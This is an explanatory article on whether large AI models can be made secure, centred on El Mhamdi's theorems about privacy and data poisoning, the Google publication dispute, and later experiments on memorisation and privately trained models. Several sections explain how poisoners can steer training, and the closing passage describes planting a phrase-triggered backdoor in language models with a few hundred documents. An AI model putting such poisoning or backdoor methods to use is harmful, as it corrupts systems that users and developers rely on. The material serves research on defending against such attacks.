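# El Mahdi El Mhamdi and Yann LeCun on whether large AI models can be made safe

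## The two researchers, Le fabuleux chantier and the dispute with Google

El Mahdi El Mhamdi and Yann LeCun are machine-learning researchers who disagree about whether large AI models can be made safe. These include the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on YouTube or Facebook. El Mhamdi, a professor at École Polytechnique near Paris, and seven co-authors argue that a model which learns from huge amounts of internet users' data cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and that further research will not remove this conflict. LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, thinks engineers can make AI safe, though with a different design from today's language models. He said in remarks on the website of the Singapore Economic Development Board that the systems he is now building will be "safer and,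 in a way, more controllable". No direct debate between the two men is on record, and they do not mean quite the same thing by "safe".

LeCun is much better known than El Mhamdi. He made his name with convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images, and his system for reading handwritten digits went into bank machines in the mid-1990s. At one point it processed 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025). He has taught at New York University since 2003. In December 2013 he joined Facebook as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR. In 2019 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

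LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. Smith describes a split over strategy, in which Mark Zuckerberg wanted language-model products quickly while LeCun had been telling the public that such models would never reason and plan at a human level. A reorganisation had also placed LeCun under Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of a new division. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, works on "world models", which learn how physical situations develop and use that knowledge to plan actions. Fortune (2025) reported that he is its executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology firm Nabla, to run it. By March 2026 the Paris company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

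El Mhamdi took his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne under the computer scientist Rachid Guerraoui. An older Polytechnique Insights profile, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, lists him as both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google. He gave up the Google post in 2023. As of May 2026 he is a professor at Polytechnique, where he works with Micah Goldblum of Columbia University on AI safety and on training algorithms for language models, according to École Polytechnique's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026). Goldblum was earlier a postdoctoral researcher with LeCun. El Mhamdi therefore studies how to train language models better despite his doubts about them. His publication list at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris also includes several recent papers on corrupting models through their data, and a 2025 position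 paper, with fifteen co-authors, against treating artificial general intelligence as the guiding goal of AI research.

### How a model learns from many people

El Mhamdi's quarrel with large models grew out of his doctoral work, and following it takes a little knowledge of how training works.

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, introduced by OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training is the search for parameter values that make the model's errors small on a collection of examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the word that follows it, and the error (the "loss") measures how badly the model predicted that word. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows in which direction and how much to change each parameter to reduce the error.

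When the data come from many places, a central server has to combine many gradients. El Mhamdi, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, a set of slides from 2019, lays out the usual procedure. The server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to $n$ workers. Each worker $i$ computes a gradient $G$ from its own data $\xi_i$ and sends it back. The server averages the gradients and takes a step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x_t, \xi_i)$$

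(In practice the server also multiplies the average by a small step size.) Then the round starts again. A worker can be a machine in a data centre, and El Mhamdi points out that it can also be a social media account, because anything that produces data also produces gradients.

Averaging is the weak spot, because a single dishonest worker can choose the result. Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest workers report gradients of 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3. If a fifth worker sends −1,012, the average of all five becomes −200, and the parameter moves a long way in the wrong direction.

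In his thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020), El Mhamdi proved that training by plain averaging is brittle in this way and offered three remedies. The first, Krum, replaces the average with the single gradient closest to its nearest neighbours; in the example it would pick a 3 and ignore the liar. Krum works only if the honest gradients do not scatter too much, and the permitted scatter shrinks as the number of parameters grows. With billions of parameters, an update can point in broadly the right direction and still do damage. The second remedy, Bulyan, gives an attacker less leeway in such cases if fewer than a quarter of the workers are bad. The third, Kardam, filters gradients when the workers report at different times.

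These positive results show how to defend a model, but they depend on an assumption. El Mhamdi's 2019 slides define resilience for honest workers who all draw their data from the same source, as if every user wrote alike. Three years later, he and his co-authors called that assumption "dangerously unrealistic" for large models, and much of their pessimism comes from dropping it.

Their other worry is memorisation, where a model stores training data in a form that someone can extract. Experiments since 2017 have often found that models which fit their training examples perfectly also do well on new ones, although textbooks used to warn that such models had learned by rote and would do badly. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that the most accurate models are those that memorise. If the training data contain somebody's home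 address, a stranger may be able to obtain it by asking the model. However, a model that fits its data perfectly may still be unable to reproduce a given item, and only experiments can show how much a particular model reveals.

### The book

Before the paper, El Mhamdi wrote a book for general readers with Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator then also at EPFL. The French publisher EDP Sciences released *Le fabuleux chantier* (Hoang and El Mhamdi, 2019) in November 2019. The title means roughly "the fabulous endeavour", and the subtitle describes the task as making artificial intelligence "robustly beneficial".

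*Le fabuleux chantier* argues that the urgent danger comes from algorithms already in use. El Mhamdi told EPFL's news service, in *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, that nobody has to imagine "far-fetched, sophisticated AI" to see that AI safety is urgent. He said people worry about an AI that nobody can switch off, while millions already cannot turn off their smartphones because the apps are learning how to hold their attention.

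YouTube is the main example. The authors report that people find about 70 per cent of the videos they watch there through an algorithm's recommendations, not by searching. An algorithm with that much influence over what people watch also influences what they believe, and anyone who learns to manipulate it can push false news to a huge audience. The figure shows how viewers arrived at a video, but not what they would have watched without the recommendation or whether the video changed their minds. It does establish the scale of recommendation, which is mostly what the argument for urgency needs.

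In *Le fabuleux chantier*, Hoang and El Mhamdi propose restating ethical questions in computational terms. El Mhamdi complained that computer scientists and ethicists each treat such questions as the other's job. A recommendation algorithm makes millions of split-second choices a day about what to show, so a principle such as "do not promote hatred" has no effect on those choices until somebody turns it into something a machine can calculate. Hoang and El Mhamdi call this "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also recommend spreading data and control over many places, so that no single failure brings down the whole system. They admit that recombining scattered data safely and efficiently is hard, which is the problem El Mhamdi addressed in his thesis.

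The authors were also concerned with more powerful AI. A Swiss broadcast about the book, Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), presents the coming of "superintelligence" as a major issue for them. In the talk *The fabulous endeavor*, Hoang (2020) counted YouTube's recommender among "today's most powerful AIs" and offered a roadmap that breaks the large problem into smaller, more tractable ones. The project was hopeful in tone. In 2019, before the word "impossible" appeared, El Mhamdi was describing a construction site (the everyday meaning of *chantier*).

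EPFL announced an English edition of *Le fabuleux chantier* for 2020, but it seems never to have appeared. El Mhamdi's profile at Polytechnique Insights, written after he had joined Google, still calls it "upcoming". The English title given there has "Robustly Beneficial Information" where the French title refers to artificial intelligence.

### The dispute with Google

Google's treatment of critical research was contentious well before El Mhamdi's paper. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company after a conflict over a paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The same month Reuters reported that Google, which promised its scientists "substantial" freedom on its website, had introduced a review for "sensitive topics". Google asked researchers to consult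 legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. According to a summary in Geek News Central (2020), Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Mitchell told the Reuters reporters, Dave and Dastin, that this was becoming a serious problem of censorship.

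El Mhamdi's case became public in April 2023, in a New York Times story about the race between Microsoft and Google to release chatbots, available in full in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. According to the story, Google refused in January 2022 to let El Mhamdi, a part-time employee, publish a paper that used theorems to argue that the biggest models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned early in 2023, citing in part "research censorship", and told the newspaper that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" the benefits.

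Google has given no public reason for its decision. The story quotes a spokesman, Brian Gabriel, saying that the company continues to make responsible AI "a top priority", but the quote doesn't address this paper. It is also unclear whether the reviewers requested changes after the refusal or whether their request was itself the refusal. This matters because a demand for substantial changes could be censorship or ordinary review of a paper that claims to show something is impossible. An executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy violations, which counts somewhat against the innocent explanation because it shows that others in the company shared the concern. But Google's reviewers could have shared it too and still thought the paper overstated the problem. El Mhamdi calls the decision "research censorship", but that is only one side's account.

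### One paper, two versions

The first public version of El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues' *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* is dated 30 September 2022, about eight months after the refusal. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label security researchers use for surveys of existing results. A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to their own tasks. Five of the seven authors are from EPFL, and Hoang is listed for the Swiss association Tournesol. El Mhamdi, the only one of the seven known to have worked at Google, gives École Polytechnique as his only affiliation.

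In the section on privacy, the authors accuse large technology firms of skewing their scientists' publications, and compare the practice to the disinformation campaigns of the tobacco, sugar and oil industries. A footnote adds that, because of one author's co-affiliation, "this very paper has long been stalled by Google's approval system". The footnote predates the newspaper story by half a year and broadly agrees with it, but does not independently confirm it, since El Mhamdi co-wrote the paper. "Stalled" is also a milder word than "refused".

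In May 2023, a month after the story ran, the authors posted a second version under the title *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. It has an eighth author, Sébastien Rouault, whose thesis under Guerraoui, *Practical Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rouault, 2022), covers defences efficient enough to use. Three of the eight, including El Mhamdi, now also list an affiliation with an organisation called Calicarpa. The new version omits the footnote about Google and, in the matching passage, the comparison with the tobacco industry. The authors do not explain why. El Mhamdi had left Google by then, so he no longer needed its approval.

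The second version's wording is calmer elsewhere too. In 2022 El-Mhamdi and colleagues called it "extremely dangerous misinformation" to say that users keep their privacy if they share gradients instead of their data. A year later they called this an "extremely damaging misconception". They also changed their description of differences between users' data from "the killer" to "the bottleneck", and cut examples of anti-Muslim output from GPT-3 and a reference to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol from the opening pages. They also made a change of substance in the discussion of model size. The first version warned there that a handful of poisoned examples, "perhaps even a single" one, could make a very large model fail on a chosen input. They based this warning on a theorem about a different quantity, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is and need not equal the number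 of parameters. The second version is more careful because it omits the warning from that discussion, but it still has a co-author's drafting note ("maybe just be more direct") at the end of a paragraph.

In 2022, El Mhamdi and his colleagues wanted to slow the race for ever larger models. In the 2023 version of the paper, after ChatGPT had come out, they went further and called for a moratorium on the "premature and rushed deployment" of such models. Both versions make the same central claim, that security requires a large loss of accuracy. The new title replaces "security" with "safety", which is broader than the theorems support, because they deal only with privacy and resistance to poisoned data.

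## Why the 2022 paper says large models cannot be secured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a model cannot have security, meaning privacy and resistance to poisoned data, without losing a lot of accuracy. A model that ignored its training data would be secure, because it would leak nothing and nobody could poison it, but it would also be useless. The argument does not concern AI that pursues its own goals or escapes human control.

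The 2022 paper argues that the data used to train large models are hard to protect. Training on these data amounts to repeatedly averaging vectors from many users. Mathematicians have proved limits on how accurately anyone can compute such an average while keeping the users' data private, or when some users lie. The paper concludes that if the averages cannot be both accurate and secure, neither can the model.

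### The training data

Developers train large models on what ordinary internet users write and click because there isn't enough other data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues put English Wikipedia at about 4 billion words and the world's books at $10^{13}$ words (about 100 million books of 100,000 words each). They estimate that a billion people who each type one page a day produce $10^{15}$ words in a decade, a hundred times as much as all the books. Half the training data for Google's Pathways Language Model came from social media conversations, compared with 13 per cent from books and 4 per cent from Wikipedia. Some of the users who produce such data are malicious, and some are fake (Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019). Many don't know that developers train models on what they write.

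The models also have a very large number of parameters, $d$, and the paper predicts that the number will keep growing. One reason it gives is a rough estimate based on the brain, which has about $10^{15}$ synapses. If only 1 per cent of them are essential for conversation, a model that converses as well as a person needs $10^{13}$ parameters. The paper acknowledges that this is an oversimplification, and GPT-3 wrote fluent text with less than a fiftieth of that number. But the argument doesn't depend on the estimate, only on accuracy continuing to improve with size, as it did in the experiments the paper cites.

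Finally, the data are heterogeneous, meaning that honest users differ from one another. One person would complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with Roger Federer and another with Rafael Nadal, and more data from either would not make them agree. Even people who agree can look different when each supplies little data. Suppose the gradient from a single example varies around a user's true gradient with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ parameters. The average over $m$ examples then typically lies about $s\sqrt{d/m}$ from the true gradient, or $1{,}000s$ for a trillion parameters and a million examples.

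Heterogeneity matters most to the argument because it makes both kinds of security harder. A person with unusual data leaves a more recognisable trace in the model, and someone who supplies false data is harder to tell apart from an honest person whose data is unusual.

### From training to averaging

A limit on secure averaging suggests a limit on secure training but doesn't prove one, because there might be a way to train securely without computing a secure average.

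The 2022 paper closes this gap for poisoning with an earlier result. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when some users lie, learning from users with different data is equivalent to averaging the users' vectors. Only half of the proof matters here. If each user $n$ has a vector $x_n$ and the loss $\|\theta - x_n\|^2$, the squared distance between the model's parameters $\theta$ and that vector, then the total loss is smallest when $\theta$ is the average of all the $x_n$. A learning algorithm that withstood liars whatever the users' losses were could therefore be used to compute averages that withstood liars. If no method can guarantee such averages, no such algorithm exists.

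The proof only rules out a method that is guaranteed to work on every learning problem, whatever the users' losses were. Learning language is one particular problem and might be easier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are careful here, writing that training a large model is "unlikely to be easier" than estimating a mean, and that the impossibility applies to "general learning algorithms". For privacy, they treat the difficulty of averaging as evidence that private learning is hard, which is a weaker claim than saying the two problems are equivalent. So the theorems below are about averaging, and applying them to ChatGPT relies on a plausible argument rather than a proof.

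### The privacy bound

The authors use the standard mathematical definition of privacy, differential privacy. Let $M$ be a method, with some randomness in it, that estimates the average of a list of vectors $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, one from each user. Let $x_{-n}$ be the same list without user $n$. Then $M$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ user-level differential privacy if, for every list, every user $n$ and every set $X$ of possible outputs,

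$$\Pr[M(x) \in X] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x_{-n}) \in X] + \delta.$$

(The usual definition also requires this with the two lists swapped.) If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is close to zero, one person's participation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, so someone who studies the result can learn very little about that person's data. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor can be as high as about 20.

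A "user-level" guarantee covers everything a person contributed. Some published methods protect only one item at a time, such as a word, which El Mhamdi and his co-authors consider far too weak. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 for each item and somebody repeats a secret in five emails, the simplest calculation gives a factor of $e^{15}$, more than 3 million.

A common way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to the average. More parameters mean more numbers to blur, and more users mean that each one needs less hiding. Both effects appear in the bound that the authors adapt from Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*. Suppose that all the users' vectors lie in a ball of radius $\Delta$, and write $\bar{x}$ for their true average. Then for any private method there is some list of vectors for which

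$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x) - \bar{x}\|^2 \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta)\, d\, \Delta^2}{N^2 (\log 2d)^4}.$$

Here $c$ is an unspecified constant, and $\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta)$ increases as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. A vector with $d$ entries of ordinary size has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues take $\Delta$ to grow as $\sqrt{d}$. The bound then becomes $d^2/N^2$, apart from the logarithm and the privacy term. They conclude that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible with trillions of parameters.

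However, the logarithmic factor $(\log 2d)^4$ is large, about $6 \times 10^5$ for $d = 10^{12}$ with natural logarithms. With a billion users, $d^2/N^2$ is a million, so dividing by this factor leaves a squared error of less than 2 (before multiplying by $c$ and $\sigma$), which is tiny when spread across a trillion parameters.

The paper's conclusion is better supported than its printed formula, because Kattis and Nikolov also give a stronger bound that the paper could have used. Their bound for vectors in an arbitrary symmetric convex shape needs the logarithm, but they also give one for a ball without it. With the bound for a ball, the squared error in the same example is at least of the order of a million times $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

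The 2022 paper also misstates the theorem by omitting a condition: Kattis and Nikolov prove their bounds only for errors that are small compared with $\Delta$. A method that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private, and its error is never more than $\Delta$. The formula must therefore be wrong when it gives a minimum error larger than $\Delta$, as it does with few users and enough parameters. Capping the bound at some fraction of $\Delta^2$ is enough to fix this. The fix doesn't help anyone who wants a private model, because an error close to $\Delta$ means that the method has learned almost nothing from its users.

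El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that even this definition protects people too little, because one person's secrets are often in other people's data. If parents discuss a child's illness by email, removing the child's own data from the training set does not remove the emails about the illness.

### The poisoning bound

Suppose $f$ of the $N$ users are poisoners, who may send any vector in the ball. The server wants the average of the honest users' vectors but does not know who is honest. The theorem is that every method of estimating this average has an error of at least $f\Delta/(N-f)$ in some case.

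El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with two situations that look identical to the server. In both, the server receives $N-f$ copies of $-\Delta u$ and $f$ copies of $+\Delta u$, where $u$ is any vector of length 1.

- Perhaps the users who sent $+\Delta u$ are the poisoners. Then every honest user sent $-\Delta u$, and the honest average is $-\Delta u$.
- Perhaps the poisoners are hiding among the users who sent $-\Delta u$, and the users who sent $+\Delta u$ are honest people with unusual data. Then the honest average is $-\Delta u + \frac{2f}{N-f}\Delta u$.

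These averages are $2f\Delta/(N-f)$ apart. The server receives the same vectors either way, so it must return the same output, and no output can be closer than half that distance to both averages. The error is therefore $f\Delta/(N-f)$ or more in at least one of the situations.

If one of ten users is a poisoner, for instance, the server might receive nine reports of −1 and one of +1. The average of the honest reports is −1 if the +1 is a lie, and −7/9 if one of the −1s is. The server's best answer is −8/9, which is wrong by 1/9 either way.

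A better algorithm or a faster computer would not help, because the vectors do not contain the missing information. The server would have to know something about the users themselves, so the authors recommend research on certifying the people who provide data. Throwing out unusual vectors would not solve the problem either. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* warns that such filters may exclude minorities whose views are far from everyone else's.

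In the paper's numerical example, one user in a thousand is a poisoner, $d = 10^{12}$ and $\Delta = \sqrt{d} = 10^6$. Then $f/(N-f)$ is 1/999, the error is about 1,000 and the squared error about a million. The authors call one in a thousand "extremely optimistic" because so many fake accounts exist, and they expect generative AI to make such accounts even cheaper. If one user in ten is a poisoner, the error rises to $\Delta/9$ and the squared error to about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$.

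### Is the error large enough to matter?

In the example, $\Delta^2$ is a trillion, so a squared error of a million is only a millionth of the natural scale. In unsquared terms, one liar in a thousand can shift the average by about a thousandth of the maximum length of a vector, which is unsurprising. The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem and enters the example only through the assumption that $\Delta = \sqrt{d}$. The relative error would be the same for a model with a hundred parameters, so the poisoning bound does not show, on its own, that larger models are easier to poison.

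One good reply is that an attacker may be able to choose the direction of the error. An error of length 1,000 spread evenly over a trillion parameters changes each by only a thousandth. If the attacker concentrates it on a thousand parameters, each changes by about 32, while an ordinary entry is about 1 in size.

Comparing the error with $\Delta$ can also be misleading, because the honest average may be much shorter than $\Delta$ when users disagree. Suppose the proof is changed slightly so that half of the vectors are $-\Delta u$ and the other half are $+\Delta u$. If all the poisoners are on one side, the honest average has length $f\Delta/(N-f)$ and points towards the other side. The server cannot determine which side the poisoners are on, so even one poisoner in a thousand users can hide the direction in which the model should move. An even split is an extreme case, but content moderation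 and politics do produce close divisions.

In *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), Hoang, a co-author of the 2022 paper, gives a more general reply that does depend on the number of parameters. Hoang studied linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model, trained with a standard defence. One such defence shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Another replaces the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the gradients is smallest. Both limit how far poisoners can move the combined gradient in a single step.

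Hoang proved that poisoners can nevertheless choose the final model. In a space with very many dimensions, the gradient from a random honest example is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move. Honest examples therefore mostly cancel one another out, while the poisoners can all push the same way. Suppose there are $H$ honest examples, $P$ poisoned ones and $D$ parameters. If

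$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

and there are enough honest examples for the proof to work, then for any target model the poisoners can almost always find data that make training stay at that model once it gets there. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

This is the strongest answer to the complaint that the errors are small, since small errors in the gradients can still add up to full control of the model. But it is a theorem about regression, and it assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, which is unrealistic for text or photographs. Hoang also concedes that the earlier theory left it unclear whether a large model, once poisoned, is any worse than a smaller model trained on the same data. This was a gap in the 2022 argument, because its theorems measure the distance between an estimated average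 and the true one, while its main claim is about how well the finished model performs.

### Worst cases and false gradients

Both bounds describe worst cases, which matter in security because an attacker will look for them. But the attacker controls only the vectors that the poisoners send, and the hard case in the proof also depends on what the honest users send. In the privacy bound, no attacker chooses the data, so a private method could fail on some artificial list of vectors and still do well on the data people actually produce.

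"On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models" responds that real data are very heterogeneous. For example, it is often possible to guess who wrote a message from its style. This makes large differences between users plausible, but it doesn't show how large $\Delta$ is for any actual model, and the strength of the bounds depends on $\Delta$.

The problem would largely go away without heterogeneity, as the authors stress. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* proves that when all honest users draw their data from the same source, learning can get as close as desired to a point where the true gradient is zero, despite the liars. For heterogeneous data, the theory sets an upper limit on the damage as well as a lower one, since the same paper contains a method whose averaging error is at most about one and a half times the best possible when liars are rare and users numerous.

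Another objection is that the poisoning theorem lets a liar send any vector, whereas someone who posts false claims on a website controls only the text, and the developer's computers calculate the gradients. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) showed that this makes no difference for certain types of model, because an attacker can use false data to approach any model they could reach by sending false gradients that converge. They then extended the $f/(N-f)$ limit to data poisoning.

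The proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could end up. The losses of deep neural networks are not convex. Farhadkhani and colleagues say these networks generally fail another of the proof's conditions too, because swapping two neurons gives different parameters that compute the same thing. Their theory does essentially apply to a network's last layer if the developer keeps the other layers fixed. They also tried their attack on a simple model that reads handwritten digits. It worked with 2,000 fabricated images against 60,000 genuine ones, but a small change to the training objective stopped the attacker from taking full control.

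Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) extend this worry to neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They found that poisoned data can do damage as severe as false gradients, although less efficiently, if the attacker knows the model's parameters and can revise the poisoned data at every step of training.

### A later correction from the same group

Three of the 2022 paper's co-authors, Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta and Rafaël Pinot, have since criticised the existing theory of learning from heterogeneous users. In *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) call the established lower bounds "essentially vacuous" and say these bounds do not match experiments, though they do not single out the 2022 paper. They object that earlier researchers assumed a fixed limit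 on how much honest users' gradients differ, whatever the model's current parameters. That assumption fails even for fitting a straight line, and where it holds, the limit may be so large that the bound is uninformative.

They let the differences grow with the gradient instead. If $g_i$ is the gradient of honest user $i$ and $\bar{g}$ is the honest average, they assume that

$$\text{average of } \|g_i - \bar{g}\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\|\bar{g}\|^2.$$

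$G$ measures the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient moves away from zero. Under this assumption, Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee anything once the proportion of liars reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, which is one user in six if $B = 2$. Researchers had previously thought that learning could tolerate any minority of liars.

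Below that threshold, the unavoidable error in the loss is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2,$$

where $n$ is the total number of users and $f$ the number of liars. The number of parameters does not appear in this formula, though $G$ may grow with it. The error shrinks towards zero as liars become rarer, and the authors give a training method that matches the bound up to a constant factor, even when the loss is not convex. For a developer who can keep poisoners to one in a thousand, whether the remaining error is harmful then depends mainly on how large $G$ is for the model in question.

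## What later evidence shows about privacy, poisoning and practical fixes

Experiments are needed to show how much a real language model leaks and how easily a stranger can corrupt it, because the theorems cannot. The most useful experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

### How much models memorise

El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that large models are "designed to fit and memorize their entire training dataset". Today's language models don't have the capacity to memorize all their training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by storing them. The amount stored rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates are similar, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*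 (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. With real text, their own models memorised until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns and kept less about each text. The researchers predict that for most modern models nobody can reliably tell whether an average item was in the training data. This is an extrapolation, because none of the models they trained had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

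Memorisation is very uneven, though, so a low average does not protect everyone whose data are used in training. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

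Larger models also memorise more, as one would expect from the 2022 paper. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave models the start of a training passage and calculated the chance that the models would reproduce the rest with at most a few small changes. They counted a passage as extractable if that chance was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at least 2.57 per cent of the Wikipedia passages in their sample were extractable, or 1.42 per cent if the match had to be exact. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of extractable passages rose from 240 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 4,324 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

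But *The Great Gatsby* is all over the internet, unlike a secret in somebody's email. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how much repetition matters by inserting book passages, biographies and other texts into training data up to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger dataset memorised a text less well. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive data in larger datasets and place them early in training. This lowers the risk for most people but does not guarantee any individual's privacy.

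### VaultGemma

The privacy theorem is about models that do come with a guarantee. The nearest thing to a test of it is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain that they limited how much any one sequence of text could contribute to a training step and then added random noise. They used about 518,000 sequences in each step to offset the noise. The resulting guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.

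The privacy protection made VaultGemma considerably less accurate. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of Google's ordinary model of the same size and a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
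| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues say VaultGemma is about five years behind models trained without privacy protections. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from privacy.

The gap is widest on factual questions because differential privacy cannot distinguish an obscure fact from a secret if each appears only once in the training data. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. When the models hadn't learned a fact, they produced false statements instead of leaving it out.

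In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles and then had it write articles on the same topics. In articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of the model's claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6 per cent at $\varepsilon = 8$. The first drop was not statistically significant. The damage was worse when differential privacy applied to all of training, as in VaultGemma.

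VaultGemma does not meet the standard that El-Mhamdi and colleagues set, which is an $\varepsilon$ far below 1 for everything a person has contributed. Google's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and anyone who writes a lot online will have text in many sequences. Google also used some documents up to seven times and counted the copies separately. For seven copies of one sequence, the simplest calculation gives an $\varepsilon$ of 14, and the resulting factor of $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million, provides no meaningful protection.

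Protecting sequences rather than users also helps to explain how VaultGemma could work. The 2022 paper's objection was that very large models have more parameters than users. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences, more than twelve for each of the model's parameters.

Google's researchers tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model. The result is encouraging, but it depends on which passages they tried, and the privacy guarantee does not stop a model from learning text that recurs in many sequences. A survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), notes that related records and several contributions from one user make it hard to account for privacy in text. The 2022 paper made the same point about parents who discuss a child's illness by email.

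A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. Google promotes this to companies that want to adapt a model to their own confidential data (Sinha, 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, conference talk). El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected that it leaves the original training data unprotected. The VaultGemma team agree, and warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

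The evidence supports a permanent trade-off between privacy and learning rare information, because a model cannot learn what only one person wrote and also be almost unaffected by that person's data. It doesn't show how much usefulness a model has to lose to protect privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this loss, and much of what makes a language model useful doesn't depend on rare information.

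### Poisoned documents

In the 2022 paper's poisoning theorem, the liars are a fixed fraction of all users. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked whether an attacker needs a fixed fraction at all. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the data. The documents were meant to create what security researchers call a backdoor, so that a model would produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

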